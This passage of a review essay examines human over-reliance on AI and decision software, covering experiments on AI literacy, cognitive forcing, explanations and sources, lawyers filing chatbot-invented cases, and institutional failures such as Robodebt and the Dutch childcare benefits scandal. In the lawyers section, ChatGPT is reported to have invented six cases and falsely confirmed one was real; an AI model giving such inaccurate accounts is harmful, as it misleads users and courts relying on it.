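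A single lecture seems to do less. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them diagnose a case before and after consulting a chatbot. After consulting it, 65 students gave better diagnoses and 26 gave worse ones. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did. They apparently knew that it had changed their minds, but not whether it had improved their answers. Every student attended the lecture, so they might have done worse without it.

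Many courses teach people to check an AI's sources, which is sensible but can backfire. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 46 physicians who answered questions alone and then with AI. When a cited source seemed to support the AI's answer, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent without such a source. But physicians who had been right rejected wrong advice only 35 per cent of the time with such a source, compared with 92 per cent without one. Apparent support therefore went with greater reliance on the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The source may not have caused the whole difference, since someone who already finds an answer convincing may be quicker to see support for it. A source can also be genuine and still not apply to the patient, and only someone who knows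 medicine will notice.

### Knowing the subject

Many of the Estonian pupils needed more help with maths than with AI. The pupils rejected ChatGPT's wrong suggestions 69 times but then chose the correct answer only 22 times, or 32 per cent. Guessing among the four remaining options would have been right 25 per cent of the time.

In radiology, experience gives some protection against uncritical reliance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

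| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would not have known how much experience mattered. But even the most experienced radiologists were 37 percentage points less accurate when the suggestion was wrong. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, as a good record would in a real hospital.

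Expertise may help less when an AI explains its answer. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online volunteers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the volunteers 75.5 per cent. When it also gave its reasoning, the two groups no longer differed significantly. These figures include mistakes that people would have made without AI, so they overstate over-reliance in both groups.

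People still seem to need competence in the subject more than general AI literacy. In the emissions experiment described earlier, people caught most garbled figures but missed most errors they needed to know the accounting rules to spot. A four-minute text about chatbots wouldn't have taught them those rules. An office with a small training budget might do better to spend it on teaching benefits law. But competence takes years to acquire, and people who let AI do the work may never acquire it, as the programmers learning a new software library showed.

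### Less awe, more confidence

In 2025 Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel reported that people with lower AI literacy were typically more receptive to AI, although they didn't consider it more capable or more ethical. They were more likely to see it as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seemed to require human qualities.

Explaining how AI works might make people less eager to use it, which could reduce over-reliance. But being eager to use AI is different from accepting its mistakes, since an enthusiast may still check every answer and a sceptic who has to use AI at work may be too busy to check any.

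Knowing about AI may also make people overconfident. In their first study, Daniela Fernandes and colleagues gave 246 people logic problems from the American law school admission test and let them use ChatGPT. Participants scored about 3 points above a baseline for people without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points (*Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026). People who considered themselves more AI-literate overestimated more, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. People who feel sure they use AI well have less reason to check its answers.

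This doesn't show that AI courses cause overconfidence. People who overrate their logic may also overrate their knowledge of AI, and that alone could produce the pattern. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to a course and then compare how well everyone judged their own scores. Both findings could also be true of the same person, who might be less impressed by AI after a course but too confident when using it.

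### 52 papers out of 1,686

Little of the research on AI in education can settle questions like these. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed 1,686 papers and found strong evidence of cause and effect in only 52. Education Week's report on the review, *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), notes that almost all the uses of AI it covered came with caveats.

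Of 868 papers added since the previous review, 201 were randomised trials or similar studies, but only 32 met the Stanford team's standard. An AI model did the first round of sorting and may have excluded some good studies. Most of the new studies took place in universities rather than schools. They mainly tested whether students learned their subject, and seldom whether students noticed an AI's mistakes.

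The review suggests that students learn more when they use AI to explain things than when it does the work for them, although neither reliably improves learning. In one trial, 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an essay about it. Those with AI knew more about the topic, both immediately and a week later. The benefits lasted better among students who mostly asked for explanations than among those who mostly asked for drafts. But the students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more interested in the topic.

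Another study looked for copying by comparing maths problems written as text, which students could easily paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which they couldn't. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did relatively worse on the text problems in supervised tests. This fits the idea that students who skip the practice don't learn the skill.

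Making students struggle doesn't always help, though. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who got the correct answer and an explanation immediately did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints from the AI. Walker and colleagues also report that students who were better at writing prompts and at filtering and verifying AI answers learned more from ChatGPT. That is a point in favour of AI literacy, but the researchers measured these skills and didn't teach them, so it isn't evidence that a course would have the same effect.

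Pooling more studies doesn't necessarily give a better answer. Barshay (2026) reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* that all 39 meta-analyses of research on AI in education found substantial benefits, but that an audit of 14 of them found serious flaws. One of the underlying studies compared nursing students who had three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions. The economist David Deming has read more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, and is now somewhat optimistic. He recalls in *The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) that the few good studies available in January clearly showed harm from AI without guidelines or guardrails.

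### Article 4

The European Union wrote AI literacy into law before most of this evidence existed. From February 2025, Article 4 of its AI Act required organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Organisations had to consider what their staff already knew, how they would use the system, and whom it would affect.

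In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with a weaker one, under which the Commission and national governments would encourage organisations to provide training. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that Parliament and the member states then negotiated. The amended Act has been in force since July 2026, so guides to the original article or the Commission's proposal may not match the current wording.

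Neither the original article nor the proposal required anyone to find out whether staff could catch a wrong answer. In its guidance on the original, the Commission said employers didn't have to measure employees' knowledge of AI. An employer could comply by running a course that didn't change anyone's decisions. A benefits office could easily test its course by giving officers old claims with known outcomes and changing a few of the scores. It could then compare how many wrong and right scores the officers accepted before the course, just after it and six months later.

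Some critics want AI literacy to cover much more than how to use AI well. Monett and Grigorescu argue in *Deconstructing the AI Myth* that people should also learn to ask who profits from a system, which rights it erodes and whether anyone should use it at all. These questions won't help an officer notice that a particular score is wrong, but they might prompt someone to ask why the supplier set the cut-off at 70, which affects every claim.

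### When there is no time to check

If the officer has to clear sixty claims by the end of the day and has no time to open the files, the first number in the calculation is zero, and no course can help the officer catch errors by checking. An officer who has learned only to be sceptical can still reject some scores on instinct, but this will probably make the decisions worse, as it did for most of the bail judges.

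Training can make a large difference when people have even a little time to check files. An expert who can check only three files a day, but knows where the software tends to fail, catches 3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.81 errors a day, more than the 0.6 that the untrained officer caught by checking 12 files at random.

People who lack expertise may check an answer carefully and still not see what is wrong with it. A patient who asks a chatbot about a lump can learn to notice contradictions and invented sources, but not to recognise a plausible misdiagnosis. A short course could still teach the patient that some questions need a doctor, however convincing the chatbot's answer is. The French workshop left out decisions about when not to use AI, which may be the most useful lesson for people who can't judge the answers.

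Managers may need training more than officers do, since they decide how many claims an officer must clear and whether an officer who disagrees with a score must write a paragraph or just click a button. A manager who learns how often rushed staff miss errors could give them time to check the riskiest files. If the manager keeps the target at sixty claims a day, training the officers may only make it easier to blame them for mistakes.

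## Whether working methods and professional norms help

An office can arrange the work so that officers have to think before accepting a machine's answer, instead of teaching them to do so. For example, it might hide the fraud score until the officer has written down an opinion. Researchers call a step like this cognitive forcing. Doctors and pilots used checklists and deliberate pauses for the same purpose long before anyone tried them with AI.

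### Deciding first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of cognitive forcing on 199 online volunteers. For each photograph of a meal, the volunteers picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and explained them, but it missed the right ingredient in a quarter of the photographs. Its suggestion appeared at once in the ordinary versions, while the forcing versions made people answer before seeing it (they could then change their answer), wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted to see it.

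| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled people's success, but they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Forcing made almost no difference to overall accuracy. Judging by the figures, when the AI was right, people found the ingredient about 72 per cent of the time with ordinary suggestions and 67 per cent with forcing, and this drop cancelled most of the gain from the cases where the AI was wrong. When Buçinca and colleagues also counted the choice of replacement, the difference in over-reliance could have been due to chance. The three forms of forcing didn't differ reliably from one another, so the experiment gives an office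 no basis for choosing between them.

The experiment provides only limited evidence for its other well-known finding, that people liked the most effective designs least. People who did better when the system's suggestions were wrong tended to trust it less and be less keen to use it, but they may have noticed more of its mistakes. Average ratings for trust and preference didn't differ significantly between the forcing and ordinary versions, although people found the forcing versions more complex.

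Forcing may also help people who enjoy hard thinking more than it helps others. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, volunteers who enjoy hard thinking went from 2 per cent correct to 11 per cent with forcing. The others went from 3 per cent to 6, which could be chance.

In an office, the main obstacle to judging claims before seeing the score is time. If an officer needs 15 minutes to judge a claim without the score, sixty claims take 15 hours. But the office could have officers record their opinion before seeing the score on only a random tenth of the claims, which would take an hour and a half. It could then use these records to find out how often the score changed a right opinion into a wrong one.

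### When an explanation helps

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested the plausible idea that people will reject a bad answer if they can see the bad reasoning behind it. The study used 1,626 people and an AI about as accurate as they were. The tasks were to judge whether reviews of beer and books were favourable, and to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test.

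On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when the AI showed only how confident it was, and 88 per cent when it also highlighted the words behind its answer. On all three tasks, people and AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not reliably increase the gain. Explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and the logic questions they also made people less accurate when it was wrong. This did not happen on the book reviews, perhaps because most people could see the AI's mistakes there themselves.

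An explanation of this kind is a case for the answer, and people can find a case persuasive without testing it. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that whether people test it depends on how much work it saves them. Someone with an AI's answer can accept it, check it or do the whole task alone. The earlier rule for when checking pays compared its cost, *c*, with the average cost of accepting the answer, (1 − *a*)*L*, where *L* is the cost of a mistake. If doing the task alone costs *d*, a person who wants to keep costs down will choose whichever is smallest of

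(1 − *a*)*L*, *c* and *d*.

An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it lets people check an answer in less time than they would lose on average by accepting it or spend doing the task themselves. For example, if an AI is wrong one time in five and a mistake wastes 20 minutes, accepting its answer wastes four minutes on average. A person will do a one-minute task alone but accept the answer to a ten-minute task. They will check the ten-minute task's answer if the explanation takes two minutes to check, but not if it takes eight.

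The experiments tested 731 people on mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time and highlighted a path to explain its answer. On small and medium mazes, the path made no clear difference to over-reliance. On large mazes, which took effort to solve, it reduced over-reliance because people could follow the path and see where it went through a wall. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent, as the formula predicts, because a bigger reward raises *L*.

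In one version of the experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it followed a wrong answer. That is a tiny group, but the result suggests that people will reject a mistake when they can see it. However, the researchers built their AI so that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken path, while a chatbot's wrong answer often comes with reasons that look fine. A benefits office would do better to ask its AI for evidence it can check, such as two documents in the file that contradict each other, than for a fluent paragraph about patterns consistent with fraud.

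### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources should also make checking easier. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
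|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | −11 points |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points |
| Both | 80% | 77% | +3 points |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came with nothing added, people agreed more with wrong ones than right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both. Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

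They did so even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had sources but didn't open them. The people who opened sources may already have been more careful. The sources in this experiment were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. Sources that lack these qualities can mislead, as they did the doctors in the previous section, who followed wrong advice more often when a source seemed to support it.

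Visible contradictions also helped. One wrong answer said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with self-contradictory answers like this 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for wrong answers with consistent explanations. But only three answers contradicted themselves, and Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions at random, so those questions may have been easier. Companies could use software to find contradictions and point them out.

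### Warnings, highlights and missing answers

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on whether people notice information that AI has invented. According to the review, general warnings about AI mistakes, though easy to add, have the weakest and most mixed effects of the remedies studied. In one experiment it cites, a line saying that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors in three different kinds of task.

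Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared a warning with two more elaborate measures. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions and estimate the number of beans in two jars, then gave them advice from GPT-4o and let them answer again. One group got plain advice, and a second got the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers coloured the words that the model had been least sure of. A fourth group got the reasoning without the final answer. These are the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

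| | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| Uncertain words coloured | 52% | 38% |
| Final answer left out | 58% | 37% |

All three measures made people follow less wrong advice, but only the reminder reliably improved the ratio of right advice followed to wrong. None of the measures improved that ratio on the jars. Leaving out the last step of the calculation there reduced the share of people who moved towards bad advice from 85 per cent to 57, but also reduced the share who moved towards good advice from 91 per cent to 67. People shown the incomplete calculation also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had taken over their first answer.

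As with the Estonian pupils, extra wariness does more harm when the AI is usually right. Suppose a person disagrees with an AI in 1,000 cases and the AI is right in 900. At the rates in the table, colouring the uncertain words would lead the person to accept 18 fewer wrong answers and 126 fewer right ones. The colouring would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. But the drop in right answers accepted might be due to chance, so the true ratio could be much lower.

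Colouring words by the probability a model gives them may also mislead people about what is uncertain. A model can give similar probabilities to "large" and "big", where the choice doesn't matter, and a high probability to a date it has made up.

The reminder's success is surprising given the rest of the evidence, and basing a policy on it would be a mistake. Bo and colleagues expect a fixed reminder to lose its effect as people get used to it, and each of their participants saw it only four times. Everyone in the trial also had to answer before seeing the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing. An office worker who sees the same reminder under every answer, without having first formed an opinion, may well ignore it.

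People were poor judges of how well they had used the advice. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they wrongly relied on the AI or wrongly ignored it than when they made the right choice.

### Plans, essays and hidden influence

Many of the tasks people now give AI have no single right answer to accept or reject. An assistant may first propose a plan for a report and then write it, so a mistaken assumption in the plan affects everything that follows. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review such plans. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to work out what would change if a key step were different, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without making the work feel harder. Combining the two tasks was no better than asking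 about assumptions alone, and may have been worse.

Participants nevertheless thought the what-if questions were more helpful. This is better evidence than the meal experiment for the idea that people don't favour the methods that protect them best. A company that chose between the two by asking its users would probably have picked the less protective one.

Another approach is to tell writers that the AI has a point of view. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces, on subjects such as a favourite festival, with an AI that offered to complete their sentences. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, such as the importance it gave to family, work and religion. In the group that saw only this chart before writing, the AI supplied 24 per cent of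 the final text, compared with 36 per cent for people who saw no chart. Two other groups answered questions about their own values before seeing the AI's. The AI's share of the text fell less in these groups, and the reductions could have been due to chance.

The chart seems to have worked as a general nudge, because most of the AI's suggestions were unrelated to the values on it. The experiment also couldn't show whether people had relied on the AI too much in the first place, since someone who accepts "spending time with family" as the end of a sentence about Diwali may have been about to type it.

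AI can influence people's writing even when they don't copy it. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, had 47 people write about a short story, and those who saw an AI's answer drifted towards its vocabulary, sentence structure and tone. The drift was clearest when the AI had written a full answer. When it gave only bullet points, tone was the only feature that shifted reliably. This is some reason to ask an assistant for bullet points instead of a full answer, although the two were used for different tasks, which may explain part of the difference.

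Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as a person types, how closely the text resembles the AI's. They tested it with four students. One tried to lower the bars, while another concluded from them, "I could rely more on it". The editor may well make people more aware of the AI's influence, but nobody has yet measured whether it reduces reliance.

### Accountable for what?

All these measures act on one person at one screen, but people also check their work because somebody may ask about it. In 2000 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that used a flight simulator like the one in Skitka's earlier work. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of omission and commission than students who were not held accountable. Accountability for other things, such as responding quickly,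 did not reduce errors in the same way.

That result applies to the benefits office, where officers are accountable only for clearing sixty claims a day. If the manager also reviewed a few of each officer's decisions every week and asked how the officer had reached them, the officer would have a reason to open the files.

Accountability seems to work less simply with professionals. In the 1998 study of airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine, telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no clear difference. Pilots are already accountable because their licences and lives depend on the flight, so an experimenter's interview probably adds little. Pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful people to begin with.

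In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people think more critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain their reasoning to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they tend to say it. An officer who has to justify disagreeing with the score, but not agreeing with it, can tell that the manager prefers agreement.

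### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers should be a favourable case for professional norms. They have long had a duty to check what they file, judges and opponents read it, and confirming that a cited case exists takes only a few minutes.

In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against the airline Avianca. The brief cited six cases that the chatbot had made up. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had answered yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine on Schwartz, a colleague who had signed the brief, and their firm, and newspapers around the world reported it. The court did not need a new rule about AI, because American federal rules already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before signing a filing. Blanchard and colleagues report that courts in several jurisdictions have since punished lawyers for the same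 thing, treating it as a failure to verify rather than an excusable fault in a tool.

The cases continued anyway. By November 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions about material that AI had invented. Many of them concern people who represented themselves and may never have heard of a duty to check citations, so the total overstates how often lawyers failed to check them.

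A count of court filings found to contain invented cases can't show whether lawyers are getting more careless unless we also know how many filings were prepared with AI. Suppose that in one year 100 of 10,000 filings written with AI contain an invented case, and in the next year 500 of 100,000 do. The count rises fivefold while the rate falls from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The count also rises because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, and it leaves out those that nobody notices. It does show that a clear duty, public embarrassment and fines together have not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases.

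Fines of this size may be too small to make lawyers check their citations. Suppose a brief has 20 citations and each takes three minutes to look up. Checking them all takes an hour, worth $300. If one brief in 50 contains an invented case and every one leads to a $5,000 fine, skipping the check costs $100 per brief on average, so a lawyer who cared only about the fine would skip it. Most lawyers also care about their clients and their reputations, and those concerns are the main reason they stay honest.

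An invented case is about the easiest AI mistake to catch. A real case that doesn't support the argument is harder to catch, because somebody has to read it. If lawyers sometimes fail to check that a case exists, they probably fail more often to check that it supports the argument, and far fewer of those failures will reach a database.

### Saying that you used AI

Some courts responded by asking lawyers to disclose their use of AI. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked whatever it wrote. A federal appeals court proposed a similar rule later that year but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected, many of them arguing that existing rules already covered the problem.

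They had a point, but a certificate does make a lawyer stop when filing, much as a checklist does. Its value depends on what the lawyer has to certify. A judge learns little from "I used AI," and will learn nothing from it once almost every lawyer can say it. "I have read every case cited here" describes a specific check, so a lawyer who signs it without having read the cases has lied, not just overlooked something.

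In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less if that person admitted using AI. An employee who follows a workplace disclosure rule can therefore lose standing to a colleague who quietly breaks it. A manager can reduce this problem by asking everyone what they checked in each document and how, whether or not they used AI.

### When the schedule assumes the machine's speed

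Professionals need time to follow a norm of checking, and AI tends to reduce that time. Suppose a legal memo used to take ten hours. With AI, a draft takes one hour and a proper check takes four, so the firm could do the work in half the time. But the partner sees a finished-looking draft after an hour and starts promising clients memos in two hours, which leaves only one hour for the check.

A junior lawyer who still checks everything now takes five hours and looks slow next to a colleague who checks nothing, whose mistakes, if any, may not surface for months. Checking can disappear this way even if everyone at the firm still believes in it. The careful lawyers get worse reviews, new recruits copy the people who are doing well, and eventually hardly anyone follows the written policy on checking.

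In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of software that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. The doctors were qualified and had a professional duty to exercise medical judgement, which nobody can do in 1.2 seconds. Cigna disputed the account and said that the system sped up payment for routine care.

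Professional bodies could help by stating how long a proper check takes, much as airlines limit pilots' flying hours. A junior lawyer could then point to the standard when a partner asks for a memo in two hours. The partner would still have to accept that, with proper checks, AI halves the cost of a memo instead of cutting it by nine-tenths, and a rival firm that skips the checks would charge less.

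## Oversight, appeal and liability: what institutions can do

Institutions decide how many files an officer must clear, what happens to a claimant who doesn't answer a letter, and who pays for mistakes. An officer can't change any of these by being more careful. Two governments got these decisions badly wrong in the 2010s, and official inquiries later worked out how.

### Robodebt

In 2015 Australia began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid benefits. Software compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. The agency had looked for such differences before, but its compliance officers had examined each file and could ask employers for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the official inquiry's report, quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report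 Excerpts*. The new scheme started with 866,857 possible overpayments, which would have taken the officers about 43 years to review, so the agency planned to do nearly everything online.

If someone didn't explain the difference, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, so this gave the right answer only for people with steady earnings.

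In an invented example, a benefit is worth $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman spends half the year looking for work, earns nothing, and claims $500 in each of 13 fortnights. Then she finds a job that pays $2,000 a fortnight and stops claiming. She has received what she was due. But the software averages her $26,000 in earnings over the whole year, which gives $1,000 a fortnight, and at that income she would be due only $50. It records an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or $5,850, and a 10 per cent penalty brings the debt to $6,435.

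Under the old system, officers had to find out whether a debt existed, but now the woman had to prove that she didn't owe one, perhaps with payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told her to keep.

The government had plenty of warning. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. A pilot indicated that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. A staff member told a journalist in early 2017 that the debts were often wrong, and that officers "are not allowed to check" the results against evidence people had already supplied. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated that year, officials concealed the legal advice.

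The scheme continued until November 2019. In 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded that the government's averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. The government repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of $1.751 billion. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some of the people the government pursued went without food, and some died by suicide.

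Many of the staff saw the errors, but the agency stopped them from making corrections, so automation bias among the staff was not to blame. Senior managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved, so a wrong debt counted as a success until somebody overturned it.

The ministers who approved the scheme did cede a decision. The proposal they received didn't mention averaging and said that the way of assessing income would not change, so they let a formula settle hundreds of thousands of debts without considering whether it should. Some officials did worse than cede a decision. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people. Better incentives might have made lying less tempting,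 but the two officials were still responsible for it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority, which also paid childcare benefits, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. From 2012 it treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a form incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the childcare costs, and it regarded dual nationality as suspicious, according to NL Times (2020). Parents lost the benefit without learning why, and then had to repay what they had already received.

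Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €10,000 and the parents should pay €2,000. They pay only €1,800. A proportionate rule might reclaim a few hundred euros. The tax authority would have reclaimed the whole €10,000, 50 times the shortfall. The country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law for years, until October 2019.

From 2013 the authority used a model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant was Dutch, and these scores helped determine who became a victim. An official reviewed the highest-scoring applications, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official got no information about why an application had scored highly. That official was in a worse position than the benefits officer who saw a score of 81 and could at least ring the claimant.

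The tax authority gave up the choice of whom to suspect when it let an unexplained score direct its checks. But the score didn't set the penalty. Even a perfectly fair and accurate model would have found parents who really had paid €200 too little, and the rule would have ruined them too. Parliament had passed the law, judges let the authority apply the harshest reading of it, and ministers wanted a hard line on fraud. The first parliamentary inquiry found that all of them had a role, according to *'Unparalleled wrong' was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (Dutch News, 2020).

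After a second inquiry, Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) listed broken marriages and lost homes among the effects and reported that social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from affected families. The benefits decisions may not have caused every removal, but demands for tens of thousands of euros are unlikely to have helped these families.

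### A person in the loop

After failures like these, governments usually promise that a person will check the software's output. Engineers call this keeping a human in the loop.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills and official documents that provide for such oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

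Green argues that none of these approaches does what its supporters want. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone click "confirm". Officials who have discretion tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases, as most of the bail judges did. No policy in the survey defines "meaningful", though the documents suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the other information. But officials can often disagree already, explanations may make them more trusting when the algorithm is wrong, and a score changes what people pay attention to even when they try to consider everything.

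The second problem this creates is that a promise of oversight makes a bad system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to see a risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score that is not allowed to change any sentence is useless, while one that does change sentences raises all the worries about accuracy and fairness that the court had set out to calm. This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, since a court could let a score influence some sentences without deciding any. But the court never explained how a judge would keep to that limit.

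Promising human oversight of an algorithm also makes it easier to blame the overseers for its errors. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators. But the department's leaders had chosen to use the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

Green's evidence that people are poor overseers is stronger than the evidence that oversight policies lead governments to adopt bad algorithms. Testing the claim about adoption would require comparing what governments adopt with and without such policies, but Green offers examples instead. The Wisconsin case is the strongest example because the court made discretion a condition of using the score.

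### Thirty files in a day

Oversight can also fail because reviewers have too little time. Suppose an officer has 450 minutes to review 30 flagged files, or 15 minutes a file. If a proper check takes 45 minutes, the officer can check only ten files and has to approve the other twenty unchecked, but the office's records will show that a trained person approved all thirty.

Suppose also that six of the flags are wrong and that a proper check catches 80 per cent of wrong flags. If the officer picks files at random, the ten checked files will on average contain two wrong flags, of which the officer will catch 1.6. The remaining 4.4 of the six wrong flags will go through. A more diligent officer could do no better, because checking all thirty files takes 1,350 minutes, which is three people's work.

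The office could hire two more officers or raise the cut-off so that the software flags only ten files. At present, an unchecked flag counts against the claimant. The office could also give a flag no effect until an officer has recorded a proper check, and it would then pay the twenty unchecked claims as usual.

Of those twenty claims, about 16 are fraudulent and four honest. If wronging an honest family is four times as bad as catching a fraud is good, the two rules are equally good, so an office that worries more about fraud might prefer to act on unchecked flags. But an office that has to pay unchecked claimants has a reason to hire enough people or flag fewer claims, while one that can withhold their money loses nothing by being short of staff. Robodebt had the worst version of the rule that penalises unchecked claimants, because someone who never replied ended up with a debt.

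### When staff caught the errors

People can oversee an algorithm better than one might expect from Green's survey, at least under good conditions. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Since August 2016 its staff have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when they decide whether to investigate a call. The highest-risk cases carry a "mandatory" label, and staff need a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

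For part of that time, a fault made the software read some facts about families as zero, so it showed some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores staff should have seen and compared them with what staff did in 11,802 cases.

Staff investigated 66 per cent of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They did better when the fault made a family look safer than it was. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified. More than half of the investigated cases in that range that should have scored higher led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated cases.

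This is unusually good evidence because it comes from real decisions about children rather than from experimental tasks given to volunteers. But staff investigated more than half of the families mistakenly given a mandatory label. A label counts as a mistake here if it differs from what the software would have shown when working properly. The working software could also be wrong, and those errors would be harder to catch.

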